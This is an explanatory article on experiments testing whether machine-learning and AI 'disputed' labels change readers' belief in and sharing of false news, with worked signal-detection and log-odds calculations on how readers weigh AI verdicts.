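# How people judge news that carries a machine-learning warning label

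## What is a machine-learning warning, and how is its effect measured?

A machine-learning warning is a label that a platform or researcher puts on a news item to tell readers that an algorithm has rated it as disputed or false. It is one of several kinds of notice that social media companies have put on posts since 2016 to slow the spread of false news. Since 2018, researchers have run experiments to test whether readers pay any attention to machine-learning warnings.

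In an early experiment, *Trust It or Not*, Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) showed American participants a Facebook-style post with the headline "Pope Francis Orders White Women To 'Breed' With Muslims", a picture, and the publisher's name, YourNewsWire.com. For one group, a line at the bottom of the post had an exclamation mark and the words "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm". A second group read that the algorithm had "97% Accuracy". A third read that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact disputed the story, and a control group saw no label. Everyone said whether they had heard the news, how accurate they thought it was, and whether they would share it.

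### From a score to a label

The older kind of detector, a classifier, learns from items that people have marked real or fake. Its inputs are the words of the post, the picture, facts about the publisher and the accounts that posted it, and the pattern of its spread. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the steps. The program converts the text and the image into lists of numbers and may check whether the two agree (a caption about a Category 5 hurricane over footage of calm weather counts against the item). It then combines the evidence into one score, scaled to between 0 and 1, where 1 means fake. If the score is above a threshold the developers have chosen, the program classifies the item as fake.

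*Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026) traces a shift toward systems that also look things up. In the design described in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a large language model can first split a complicated claim into smaller ones, then search for evidence, and finally write a justification and give a verdict. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested systems whose possible verdicts are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". Search was the weak step, since accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the researchers supplied the correct evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, found something similar with 15 models from 2024 and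 early 2025. Web search helped moderately, and summaries of PolitiFact's articles helped far more, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models were often given the answer.

Whether a post counts as misleading depends on the threshold as well as the model's score. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rate about 2.6 million posts from X, without web search, from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading). To choose the threshold, they ran the model on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had already judged. Even the claims PolitiFact rated true scored 0.656 on average, so a threshold of 0.5 would have been too low. They chose 0.86, at which the model caught 92.3% of the false claims but cleared only 52.2% of the true ones.

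Those two figures correspond to the two errors that any such system makes, flagging true items (here 47.8% of them) and missing false ones (7.7%). Raising the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Only a better score can reduce both, and even a better score may not. The full-sized GPT-5.4, with a cut-off of 0.742, did 13.5 points better on true claims but 1.5 points worse on false ones.

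A detector that does very well in tests can still produce many wrong warnings, because how often a flag is right also depends on how much of the news is false. Nine in ten of the PolitiFact claims were false, so nearly every flag was correct. In a feed of 1,000 posts of which 100 are false, the smaller model, with the same error rates, would flag about 92 false posts and 430 true ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. The share would probably be higher in a real feed, because PolitiFact picks claims that already look doubtful, and ordinary true posts should score lower. Chuai and colleagues used the scores to count misleading posts and never showed them to readers as labels.

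A label can also convey some of the uncertainty that a single threshold would hide. *FakeSpotter* (2026) presents a tool that sorts items into six worded bands, from "very likely true" to "very likely misinformation". In a test on 153 items, 88% of those labelled "very likely misinformation" were false, as were 9% of those labelled "very likely true". The band next to "very likely true", whose label begins "likely true", was less accurate, with 32% of its items false.

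### Neighbouring labels

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) distinguishes veracity labels, which warn readers about an item's accuracy or reliability, from context labels, which add background, such as YouTube's notice that a government funds a channel. Machine-learning warnings and fact-checker labels such as "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact.com" are both veracity labels. They can be worded almost identically, differing only in the source they name.

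Crowd notes rely instead on people's judgment. On X, volunteers in the Community Notes programme write notes explaining why a post may mislead, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm counts the ratings, and X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed with each other agree that it is helpful. A post may therefore lack a note because the raters could not agree.

AI-generated labels, by contrast, describe how content was made. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants judged the origin of videos by telling deepfakes (videos fabricated or altered by software) from real ones. An AI-generated label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, because a synthetic picture can illustrate a true report and a person can write a lie. Whether readers understand this is a separate question.

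In practice, the categories overlap in how warnings are produced. Software may pick the posts that human fact-checkers review, and language models now help draft community notes. In the experiments, at least, a warning counts as a machine-learning warning if the label names a machine as the judge.

### From "disputed" tags to automated verdicts

Facebook introduced the format in December 2016. In *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, Mosseri (2016) explained that Facebook would use reports from users, "along with other signals", to send suspicious stories to outside fact-checking organisations. If they judged a story fake, Facebook would flag it as disputed, link to the explanation, and show a further warning to anyone about to share it. Fortune (2016) reported that the company's software would also look for signs of fake news. Software therefore helped select stories for checking from the start,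 but people decided whether they were fake. Fortune (2017) reported that by March 2017 some users who tried to link to a story saw a red alert naming Snopes and the Associated Press.

The flags lasted about a year. In December 2017, Lyons (2017) announced in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles* that Facebook would show other articles on the same subject instead. Lyons cited academic research suggesting that a red flag might entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct. A Facebook designer gave two other reasons in IBTimes UK's *Facebook explains why it will no longer use red 'Disputed Flags'*: readers could not easily tell which part of a story was false, and finding out took too many clicks.

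The fear that warning labels backfire now looks less justified. Martel, in *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, pooled 21 experiments with 15,983 participants and found that warning labels on average reduced both belief in false headlines and sharing of them. Facebook's own evidence was that Related Articles led to fewer shares than the flag did, which is consistent with the flag also reducing sharing, but by less.

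Seo and colleagues ran their experiments in July and October 2018, after Facebook had dropped the flag. They kept the flag's basic form but changed the source of the warning. Machine verdicts on news were mostly hypothetical then, but they have since become common. Fact-checking organisations test language models, and millions of people ask chatbots whether a claim is true, sometimes on the same platform where they saw it.

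### Belief, sharing and discernment

The most common measure of a warning's effect is perceived accuracy, which is how accurate readers rate a headline. Seo and colleagues used a five-point scale from "Very inaccurate" to "Very accurate". Horne asked a similar but not identical question, how much participants trusted the information. Seo and colleagues also measured sharing intention, which is how likely readers say they are to share an item, on a scale from "I would never share news like this one" to "I would love to share news like this one".

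Accuracy ratings and stated intentions to share are both self-reports. Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions*, point out that accuracy ratings are easy to collect but can be influenced by a person's existing beliefs, and that stated intentions may not match what people do. Observing what people share avoids the second problem, but people share things for many reasons, so a count of shares does not show what they believed.

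People's belief in a post and their willingness to share it can differ considerably. In Horne's data, the correlation between trusting a post and being willing to share it was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. Horne also cites a 2021 report in which older people shared more misinformation than younger people but were less likely to believe it. A label can also change many people's judgments of accuracy but barely reduce sharing, because willingness to share false headlines can be low even without a warning. In Seo and colleagues' control group, which saw no warnings, participants were willing to share just 6.5% of the false headlines.

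A warning that makes readers doubt everything lowers belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so a fall in belief does not necessarily mean that readers are judging news better. Researchers therefore measure discernment, which is how much more readers believe or share true items than false ones. The simplest measure subtracts the average rating of false headlines from the average rating of true headlines. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* treats discernment as separate from general distrust and general gullibility, and recommends reporting all three together because two interventions can improve discernment equally in quite different ways.

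### Telling skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, gives a more exact way to make this separation. It treats the reader much like the classifier above. Each headline arouses some amount of suspicion, false headlines arouse more on average, and the reader says "false" whenever suspicion passes a personal cut-off. Two proportions then describe the reader's answers. H, the hit rate, is the share of false items that the reader calls false. FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of true items that the reader calls false. From these come sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

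d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the area under the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly 1, and z(0.16) is roughly −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 89% to 99% counts for over four times as much as going from 50% to 60%. This makes sense because the last few mistakes are the hardest to eliminate.

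A d′ of 0 means that the reader calls true and false items "false" equally often, and higher values mean better discrimination. A negative c means the reader leans towards "false", and a positive c means the reader leans towards "true". In Seo and colleagues' first experiment, the control group called 72.6% of the false headlines inaccurate. They called 39.7% of the true headlines accurate and were unsure about another 35.6%, which leaves 24.7% as false alarms. The first row of the table gives the result for this group. The other two rows show invented warnings that both raise the hit rate to 83%.

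| | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, no warning | 72.6% | 24.7% | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| Invented warning A | 83.0% | 24.7% | 1.64 | −0.14 |
| Invented warning B | 83.0% | 37.1% | 1.28 | −0.31 |

An experiment that looked only at false headlines would score the two warnings as equals. But warning A helps readers tell false from true, while warning B just makes them more suspicious. Something like B's pattern occurs without any label. In *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements*, participants spotted 79.2% of false items but recognised only 47.2% of true ones, and c came out at −0.23. (The test had only two false items, so the figures are rough.)

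Seo and colleagues report a d′ of 1.17 for the control group, not 1.28, because they calculated d′ for each participant and then averaged the results. This method needs a correction because each participant judged only four false and four true headlines at a time, many got all four right, and z(1) is infinite. The researchers added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so four out of four became 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. With this correction, even a perfect participant scores no more than 2.56.

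Papers also differ in which items they treat as the "signal". *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* defines a hit as a true item that the reader calls true, which is the reverse of the definition here. Swapping the roles leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so the same value of c can indicate a tendency to call items false in one paper and true in another.

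### The algorithm that isn't there

In most of these experiments, no algorithm judged the news. Seo and colleagues state that machine learning did not generate their machine-learning warnings and that the 97% was hypothetical. They put the label on every false headline, all of which Snopes and PolitiFact had already debunked, and on none of the true ones. Horne did the same with an "AI tool" label. This design is useful because if the labelled items are identical in every group and only the name of the warner changes, any difference between the groups must come from the name.

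A drawback of this design is that the machine's warnings are never wrong. Anyone who called the labelled headlines false and the rest true would get a perfect score. A reader who copied GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts on the PolitiFact claims in the same way would have a hit rate of 92.3% and a false-alarm rate of 47.8%, for a d′ of about 1.48. That is not far above the 1.28 for Seo and colleagues' control group, which saw no labels, though the items are different and the comparison is loose.

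## Does an algorithm's "disputed" label lower belief in false headlines?

In two experiments Seo and colleagues ran in 2018, a label saying only "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm" had no clear effect on whether people believed false headlines. A version with a bar chart of reasons did somewhat better. Most later experiments have found that machine-learning warnings lower belief, usually by a small amount, though one large experiment found no decrease.

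### How the 2018 experiments worked

For each experiment, the researchers recruited 800 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They excluded incomplete responses, very fast ones, and any whose location data suggested that one person had answered twice. This left 552 participants in the first experiment and 624 in the second, with 132 to 160 in each group.

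All 24 headlines were political and came from April to June 2018. Half were false, and half were true stories from large outlets such as Reuters. In the first phase, participants judged eight headlines, four of them false, and everyone outside the control group saw a label on each false one. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about themselves and judged eight new headlines without labels. A week later, the researchers invited them back to judge sixteen headlines without labels, eight new and eight from the earlier phases.

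An answer counted as correct if the participant called a false headline inaccurate or a true one accurate. "Unsure", the middle of the five-point scale, never counted as correct. Participants chose it for more than a third of the true headlines, which is the main reason their scores on true headlines look so poor.

### Experiment 1: outlet names showing

Participants judged 56.2% of the headlines correctly with no label, 62% with the fact-checker label, 55% with the plain machine label and 57.1% with the machine label that claimed 97% accuracy. Accuracy differed significantly from the no-label condition only with the fact-checker label (p = .015, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time if the label did nothing).

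The overall percentages combine true and false headlines, but the table separates them. The share of false headlines called accurate is calculated by subtracting the shares for the other two answers from 100%.

| Label on false headlines | False: called inaccurate | False: unsure | False: called accurate | True: called accurate | Published d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 21.6% | 5.8% | 39.7% | 1.17 |
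| Fact-checker | 79.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 45.1% | 1.37 |
| Machine | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 1.12 |
| Machine, "97% Accuracy" | 74.5% | 19.7% | 5.8% | 39.7% | 1.34 |

Even without a label, participants called only 5.8% of the false headlines accurate, so a label could do little more than turn "unsure" answers into "inaccurate" ones. The fact-checker label seems to have done this. Participants who saw it also judged more of the true headlines correctly, although those had no label, and most of that gain again came from people who would otherwise have been unsure. Seo and colleagues suggest that participants took a missing label as a sign that the story was true.

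The trust ratings fit this pattern. At the end of the second phase, 40.2% of those who had seen the fact-checker label said they trusted it "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 25% for the plain machine label. But 59.2% of participants said the source of the news had most influenced their judgments of accuracy.

None of the labels significantly changed willingness to share, but the fact-checker label made participants less likely to be unsure about sharing (5.6% of answers, compared with 9.5% with no label). Neither machine label had this effect.

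### Working out d′

The fact-checker label looks less impressive when the measure is sensitivity. The group percentages are enough to calculate it roughly. The control group, with a hit rate of 72.6% and a false-alarm rate of 24.7%, had a d′ of about 1.28 and a c of 0.04. For the fact-checker group, the hit rate is 79.2%, and the false-alarm rate is what remains after the "accurate" and "unsure" answers on true headlines, 100 − 45.1 − 31.1 = 23.8%. This gives:

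d′ = z(0.792) − z(0.238) ≈ 0.813 + 0.713 ≈ 1.53

c = −0.5 × (0.813 − 0.713) ≈ −0.05

So participants with the fact-checker label told false from true a little better, and they leaned very slightly more towards calling things false.

The published values, 1.17 and 1.37, are lower because Seo and colleagues corrected each participant's scores by replacing each rate r with 0.8r + 0.1, which pulls it towards 50%. Applied to the control group's overall rates, the correction changes 0.726 to 0.681 and 0.247 to 0.298, lowering d′ from 1.28 to 1.00. Averaging over individuals then raises d′ to 1.17, because z stretches the ends of the scale and people with perfect scores pull the average up. The fact-checker figure similarly falls from 1.53 to 1.18, then rises to 1.37. The correction affects all the groups similarly, so the gap between the control and fact-checker groups stays at 0.2 or a little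 more.

On the published d′, neither the fact-checker label (p = .073) nor the "97% Accuracy" label (p = .135) had a significant advantage over no label. The "97% Accuracy" label's d′ was 1.34, almost the same as the fact-checker label's.

Nearly all of the apparent improvement in Experiment 1 depends on how "unsure" answers are scored. Participants who saw the 97% label called fewer true headlines inaccurate than the control group did (19.9% against 24.7%), but they were more often unsure about them, not more likely to call them accurate. This raised d′ because the formula counts "unsure" as a success when the headline is true and as a failure when it is false. It would be just as reasonable to count "unsure" as a form of suspicion and ask only whether the participant called the headline accurate. Scored that way, the group rates give a d′ of 1.31 for both the 97% label and no label, and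 1.35 for the fact-checker label.

### Experiment 2: outlet names removed

For the second experiment, in October 2018, the researchers removed the outlet's name from every headline because so many participants had relied on it. They also replaced the 97% label with one that included reasons. Under the words "Disputed by a Machine Learning Algorithm", three bars showed scores from 0 to 100% for the reliability of the source, the truthfulness of the content and the truthfulness of the picture or video. A short bar meant a bad score. Both the algorithm and the scores were hypothetical.

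| Label on false headlines | False: called inaccurate | False: unsure | False: called accurate | True: called accurate | Published d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 21.1% | 8.8% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checker | 73.9% | 18.4% | 7.7% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Machine | 73.8% | 19.4% | 6.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
| Machine with bar chart | 78.3% | 17.7% | 4.0% | 43.0% | 1.41 |

In Experiment 2, the fact-checker label had no significant effect. Participants scored 73.9% on false headlines with that label and 73.8% with the plain machine label. One might have expected an effect, since readers who cannot see the outlet have less to go on besides the label. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) found that a similar label reduced the perceived accuracy of false headlines shown without outlet names.

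Only the bar-chart label made a significant difference. Participants called 78.3% of the false headlines inaccurate, up from 70.1%, while their judgments of true headlines hardly changed (p = .020 for the difference between the two effects). Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.20 to 1.41 (p = .048). Unlike the gains in Experiment 1, this one doesn't depend on how one scores "unsure" answers. When calculated from the group rates, d′ rises from 1.33 to 1.58 with the usual scoring and from 1.22 to 1.57 if "unsure" counts as suspicion. The share of false headlines that participants called accurate also fell, from 8.8% to 4.0%.

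However, only 11.9% of participants reported high trust in the bar-chart label, compared with 7.5% for the plain machine label and 30.6% for the fact-checker label.

Seo and colleagues conclude that transparency makes a machine-learning warning work. They may be right, but there is a simpler explanation that the experiment can't rule out. The chart may have helped by restoring some of the information the researchers had just removed. They had removed the source, which participants in Experiment 1 named as a cue most often, and one of the chart's three bars rated the source. Testing this explanation would require a group that saw both the chart and the outlet's name, and neither experiment had one. Seo (2023), in *Empirical Studies on Platform-Driven and User-Initiated Methods for Misinformation Correction*, followed up with three more experiments on explanations, in which the wording of the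 chart mattered.

### When the labels came off

The labels' effects on judgments of accuracy did not last after the labels were gone. In the second phase, a few minutes later, participants who had seen the bar-chart label called 67.7% of the new false headlines inaccurate, compared with 69.0% in the control group. The fact-checker groups were also within about a percentage point of their control groups. Participants who had seen the plain machine label called the smallest share inaccurate in both experiments, about 65%, but these differences were not significant.

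This is limited evidence against the labels, because the second phase used new headlines and so tested whether the labels had taught participants to spot false news by themselves. It would be surprising if four one-line warnings did that. The only sign of an effect was in Experiment 2, where participants who had seen the bar-chart label were more often unsure about sharing false headlines than the control group, and less often unsure about sharing true ones (p = .043).

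A more practical question is whether people still doubt a particular story after its label is removed. Only the third phase provides evidence on this, and that evidence is weak because each participant saw just four headlines from the labelled phase again, including true ones, and the analysis combined them with four others that had never been labelled.

Only 225 of the 552 participants in the first experiment and 206 of the 624 in the second returned a week later for the third phase, leaving between 45 and 61 in each group. The bar chart's original effect on d′ was about 0.23 standard deviations. Even if all of it had lasted, a comparison between the 54 people who returned from that group and the 47 from the control group would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. The third phase therefore provides little evidence about whether the effect lasted.

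The study clearly showed that repetition made false headlines more believable. In Experiment 1, participants called 73.2% of the new false headlines inaccurate but only 61.2% of those they had seen before. In Experiment 2, the figures were 73.1% and 64.4%. These differences, of 12 and 9 points, are larger than the effect of any label in either experiment. Repetition also made true headlines seem more accurate.

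### How much the 2018 results can bear

Both positive findings are fragile. Each experiment compared three labels with a control group, which makes it more likely that at least one result will be "significant" by chance. A standard adjustment for this lowers the threshold from .05 to about .017. The fact-checker result in Experiment 1 (p = .015) would just pass, but it disappeared in Experiment 2. The two bar-chart results (p = .020 and .048) would not pass. Even this adjustment is lenient, because it doesn't account for the researchers' additional tests of recognition, uncertainty and sharing.

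The negative finding is not very firm either. In the two experiments combined, participants called 72.8% of the false headlines inaccurate with the plain machine label and 71.3% with no label, a difference of 1.5 points. The margin of error is about 3.6 points either way, which is probably too small because it treats every answer as independent. The data would fit anything from a drop of about two points to a gain of about five. So these experiments rule out a large effect of the plain label on headlines like these, but not a small one.

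Other features of the design could have made the labels look more or less effective than they are. The fictional algorithm was never wrong, which should have favoured the labels, though participants could not know this as they went along. Few people believed the headlines anyway, which left little room for the labels to lower belief. Seo and colleagues note that the participants were younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than the general public.

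The date also matters because in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, few people had knowingly used a machine that could discuss the news. Many participants may have had little idea what a "machine learning algorithm" was or why it should be able to recognise a lie. The same label could well mean more to people who use chatbots every day.

### Do later experiments agree?

Like the original study, the earliest follow-up, a small online experiment by Cui (2019), found no significant effect of a machine-learning warning on trust in fake news. But Horne tested an "AI tool" label on a much larger sample in May 2023 and found that it lowered trust in false posts by about a third of a step on a five-point scale (p < .001). A study with 140 people per group and coarse scoring could easily miss an effect of that size.

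*User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection* (Tafur and Sarkar, 2023) reports a much larger effect from a much smaller experiment. Forty people judged 40 short articles as fake or real, half of them with a verdict from a fictional algorithm. Participants recognised 63% of the fake articles without a verdict and 85.7% when the algorithm correctly called them fake. The algorithm was wrong 30% of the time by design, but participants still judged more articles correctly overall with it (68%) than without it (60.5%).

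The exact size of the effect is uncertain with only 40 participants, but there are reasons to expect a bigger one here. Participants had to choose between "fake" and "real", so the algorithm's verdict could easily decide the answer for anyone who was unsure. They also accepted 37% of the fake articles without help, whereas the control group in Seo and colleagues' first experiment called only 5.8% of the false headlines accurate, so a warning had more room to lower belief here.

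In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, on four levels from "accurate" to "inaccurate", and another saw no assessment. Ratings closely followed ChatGPT's assessments and were lowest for headlines labelled "inaccurate".

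But ChatGPT presumably called those headlines inaccurate because something about them looked doubtful, and readers might have doubted them anyway. A fair test would compare ratings of the same headlines with and without the assessment. Hoq and colleagues report that "inaccurate" assessments lowered ratings in a further analysis, but they don't give the figures or separate true headlines from false ones, so the drop could include true stories that ChatGPT got wrong. The experiment is decent evidence that people move towards a chatbot's verdicts, but weaker evidence that these verdicts reduce belief in false news.

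Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, also reports an effect, but on behaviour. In a simulated social media feed, Republican participants reacted to, reposted or commented on false posts less often when the posts appeared with an AI fact-check. Hegemann did not measure belief, and people can scroll past a post they still think is true.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence on the other side. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false, and asked some participants whether each was accurate and others whether they would share it. In one condition, every headline came with a short fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT correctly judged 18 of the 20 false headlines to be false, yet the researchers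 report no significant fall in belief in those 18. Discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 0.9).

This result is hard to dismiss because the experiment was large and preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The format may partly explain the result. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues and by Horne, labels appeared only on false items, so readers could judge an item by whether it had a label. DeVerna and colleagues put a fact-check under every headline, true or false, and participants had to read it to learn the verdict. ChatGPT's verdict was also uncertain for 13 of the 20 true headlines. Readers who repeatedly saw uncertain verdicts on ordinary political news might reasonably have started to ignore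 the fact-checks.

The problem may not have been that the label came from a machine, though. Another group in the same experiment saw fact-checks written by people, and their discernment rose by 18 points. Nearly all of that gain came from greater belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones barely changed.

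## How do readers combine the warning with their own suspicion?

Readers have usually formed some impression of a headline by the time they notice a warning. Before running the small survey mentioned above, Cui interviewed four students at Pennsylvania State University about how they judged news and whether they would rely on a warning. One, Individual S, would believe a warning from "a dependable or trustable source" but would be easier to mislead if the source were unfamiliar.

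Individual A would probably click on a story with a warning to see if it was true. But if they were "suspicious already", they would conclude from the warning that the story was false. The example story was about a $1 billion donation, which Individual A instinctively doubted as "too generous to be real". Individual B thought the same story was real.

Four interviews can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is or whether the students would act as they said. Individual A's answer could mean that warnings work only on readers who are already suspicious, or that warnings lower everyone's belief but only suspicious readers end up sure the story is false. The second would be better for platforms, because the readers who most need a warning are those who believe the story.

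Cui's survey can't show how readers combine the warning with their own suspicion, because it didn't measure how suspicious participants were of a headline before they saw the label. The 100 participants judged ten true and ten false political headlines. They detected 39% of the false headlines without a label and 48.4% with one, but the label's effect on their trust in false news was not statistically significant. If half of them saw labels, the difference between the two groups' average ratings had a margin of error of about 0.4 steps on the five-point scale, so the survey could easily have missed an effect like the one Horne found.

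Cui's write-up is also unclear in two places. Cui writes that participants gave false news lower ratings when it had a warning, but the printed averages rise from 2.70 without a warning to 2.88 with one. Cui may have swapped the two numbers, which would fit the improvement in detection. Cui also describes a between-subjects study, in which each person is in only one condition, but writes that a participant saw headlines "with and without warnings". This may just mean that only the false headlines had labels.

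### The log-odds rule

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard probability rule for combining independent pieces of evidence to AI verdicts on news. A reader who is 70% sure that an item is true has odds of 7 to 3 in its favour. If a label is right 80% of the time, for true and false items alike, then 80% of false items get a "false" label but only 20% of true ones do, so the label is four times as likely to appear on a false item. A reader who sees a "false" label should therefore divide the odds by four, which gives 7 to 12, or about a 37% chance that the item is true.

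Logarithms turn this division into a subtraction. The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50%, positive above 50% and negative below it. The rule is then:

log-odds after the label = log-odds before the label + log-odds of the label

A label that is right 80% of the time adds 1.39 to the log-odds that a story is true if its verdict is "true", and subtracts 1.39 if its verdict is "false". For the reader who starts at 70%, a "false" label gives 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, or about 37%, as before. If this reader gives the label only half the weight its accuracy justifies, the sum is 0.85 − 0.69 ≈ 0.15, and belief falls only to about 54%.

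| Belief that the item is true, before the label | After a "false" label, full weight | After a "false" label, half weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 90% |
| 70% | 37% | 54% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% |

At full weight, the label lowers every reader's log-odds by the same amount, but the drop in percentage points depends heavily on the reader's initial belief. A reader who starts at 70% drops by 33 points, while one who starts at 5% drops by only 4. This is why the 2018 labels could lower belief only slightly.

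A study that only lets participants answer "true" or "false" can miss changes in belief, because a label changes an answer only if it moves the reader's belief across 50%. A reader who starts out 70% sure that a story is true crosses that line if they give the label full weight, but not if they give it half weight. A reader who starts at 30% answers "false" with or without the label, even though it lowers their belief by 20 points.

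Individual A's answer fits the rule without giving suspicion a special role. Two readers can respond to the warning in the same way and still reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. After the warning, a reader who was inclined to believe the story gives it a 37% chance of being true and is unsure enough to click and check. A reader who was already doubtful gives it a 10% chance and can dismiss it.

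The rule also suggests that people don't fully trust strong labels. If a label really is 97% accurate, it should lower an undecided reader's belief that the story is true from 50% to 3%, so almost nobody should remain unsure after seeing it. In Seo and colleagues' first experiment, the "97% Accuracy" label barely reduced the share of "unsure" answers.

Real detectors often make one kind of error, such as flagging true items, more than the other, missing false ones, so a single accuracy figure can mislead. The weight of a "false" label depends on how much more often the detector flags false items than true ones. In Chuai and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 mini flagged PolitiFact's false claims only 1.9 times as often as the true ones. Although that system catches nearly all false claims, its warning should lower a reader's confidence that a claim is true only from 70% to about 55%.

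### When the reader and the machine notice the same thing

Readers should add the warning to their own suspicion only if the label gives them new information. Suppose a reader thinks a story is 30% likely to be true because its headline is lurid, and the detector flagged it for the same reason. The label adds nothing, so the reader should stay at 30%. A reader who adds the two anyway would count the headline twice and drop to 10%.

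*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In its model, the person and the AI draw on some of the same sources, and the overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The benefit of seeing the AI's advice is the value of its new information minus the harm from using the advice badly.

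If the overlap is small, people who double-count still decide better with the AI's advice than without it. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently good one helps. With a large overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone, depending on how good the AI is. This contradicts the usual result that extra information can't hurt, which assumes that people know how their sources are related.

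This result is theoretical, and the paper's running example is medical diagnosis, where there is some evidence of the mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information. The radiologists also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the AI did not improve their performance.

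For news, the cues that readers and classifiers rely on could overlap considerably, since sensational wording and an unfamiliar outlet can both make a reader suspicious and trigger a warning. Readers who give a label less weight than its accuracy seems to justify may therefore be reasonable. They might be allowing, deliberately or not, for having already noticed some of the cues it is based on.

### How much weight do readers give an AI verdict?

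Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated these weights from an experiment described in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022). 538 Americans judged COVID-19 news drawn from 20 true and 20 false items. Each participant read an item, judged it real or fake, saw the judgments of everyone earlier in the same sequence, and then gave a final judgment for the next person to see. Most of the 480 sequences had 11 people.

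In a third of the sequences, participants saw no AI verdict. In another third, they saw it with the news item, before their first judgment. In the rest, they saw it after that judgment, alongside the judgments of earlier participants (their "peers"). The AI was a simple text classifier that the researchers had tuned to be right on exactly 75% of the items, but they didn't tell participants its accuracy. It labeled every item real or fake, so unlike a machine-learning warning, it could also mark a story as real.

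For the 2026 analysis, the researchers fitted a version of the log-odds rule in which each source of evidence has its own weight:

log-odds of answering "real" = b₀ + b₁ × own first judgment + b₂ × AI verdict + b₃ × peer tally

The first judgment and the AI verdict count as +1 for "real" and −1 for "fake". The peer tally is the number of earlier participants who answered "real" minus the number who answered "fake". Only the ratios between the weights are meaningful, because all the weights shrink together if people answer more erratically.

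On average, participants gave one AI verdict 0.49 times as much weight as their own first judgment (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). This estimate uses only the 160 sequences in which the AI verdict came second, because a first judgment made after seeing the verdict isn't purely the participant's own.

By the log-odds rule, participants should have given the AI's verdicts much more weight than they did. Their own impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, according to a pilot study, so one impression was worth about 0.06 in log-odds. The AI was right 75% of the time, so one of its verdicts was worth about 1.10, or as much as 18 impressions. The figure of 18 depends heavily on the pilot estimate, and would fall to between 5 and 6 if participants' true accuracy were 55%. But an AI verdict should have counted for more than a participant's own impression as long as participants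 were right less than 75% of the time.

The ratio of 0.49 means that participants gave the AI the weight of about half an impression. This is far less than the half weight in the table above, which is half of what the label's accuracy justifies, or about nine impressions in this experiment.

### Distrust of the AI or confidence in oneself?

A low ratio could mean that people underrate the AI or overrate themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to distinguish these two explanations. They paid participants to classify statements as true or false, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When GPT-4o's confidence was high, participants would have done better by following its estimate.

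Agarwal and colleagues compared answers given with and without the AI to estimate how strongly participants responded to the AI's estimates and to their own impressions. Participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave their own impressions too much, which accounted for almost all of the error. If the same is true of news labels, showing readers how often their first impressions are wrong might help more than persuading them that the algorithm is accurate.

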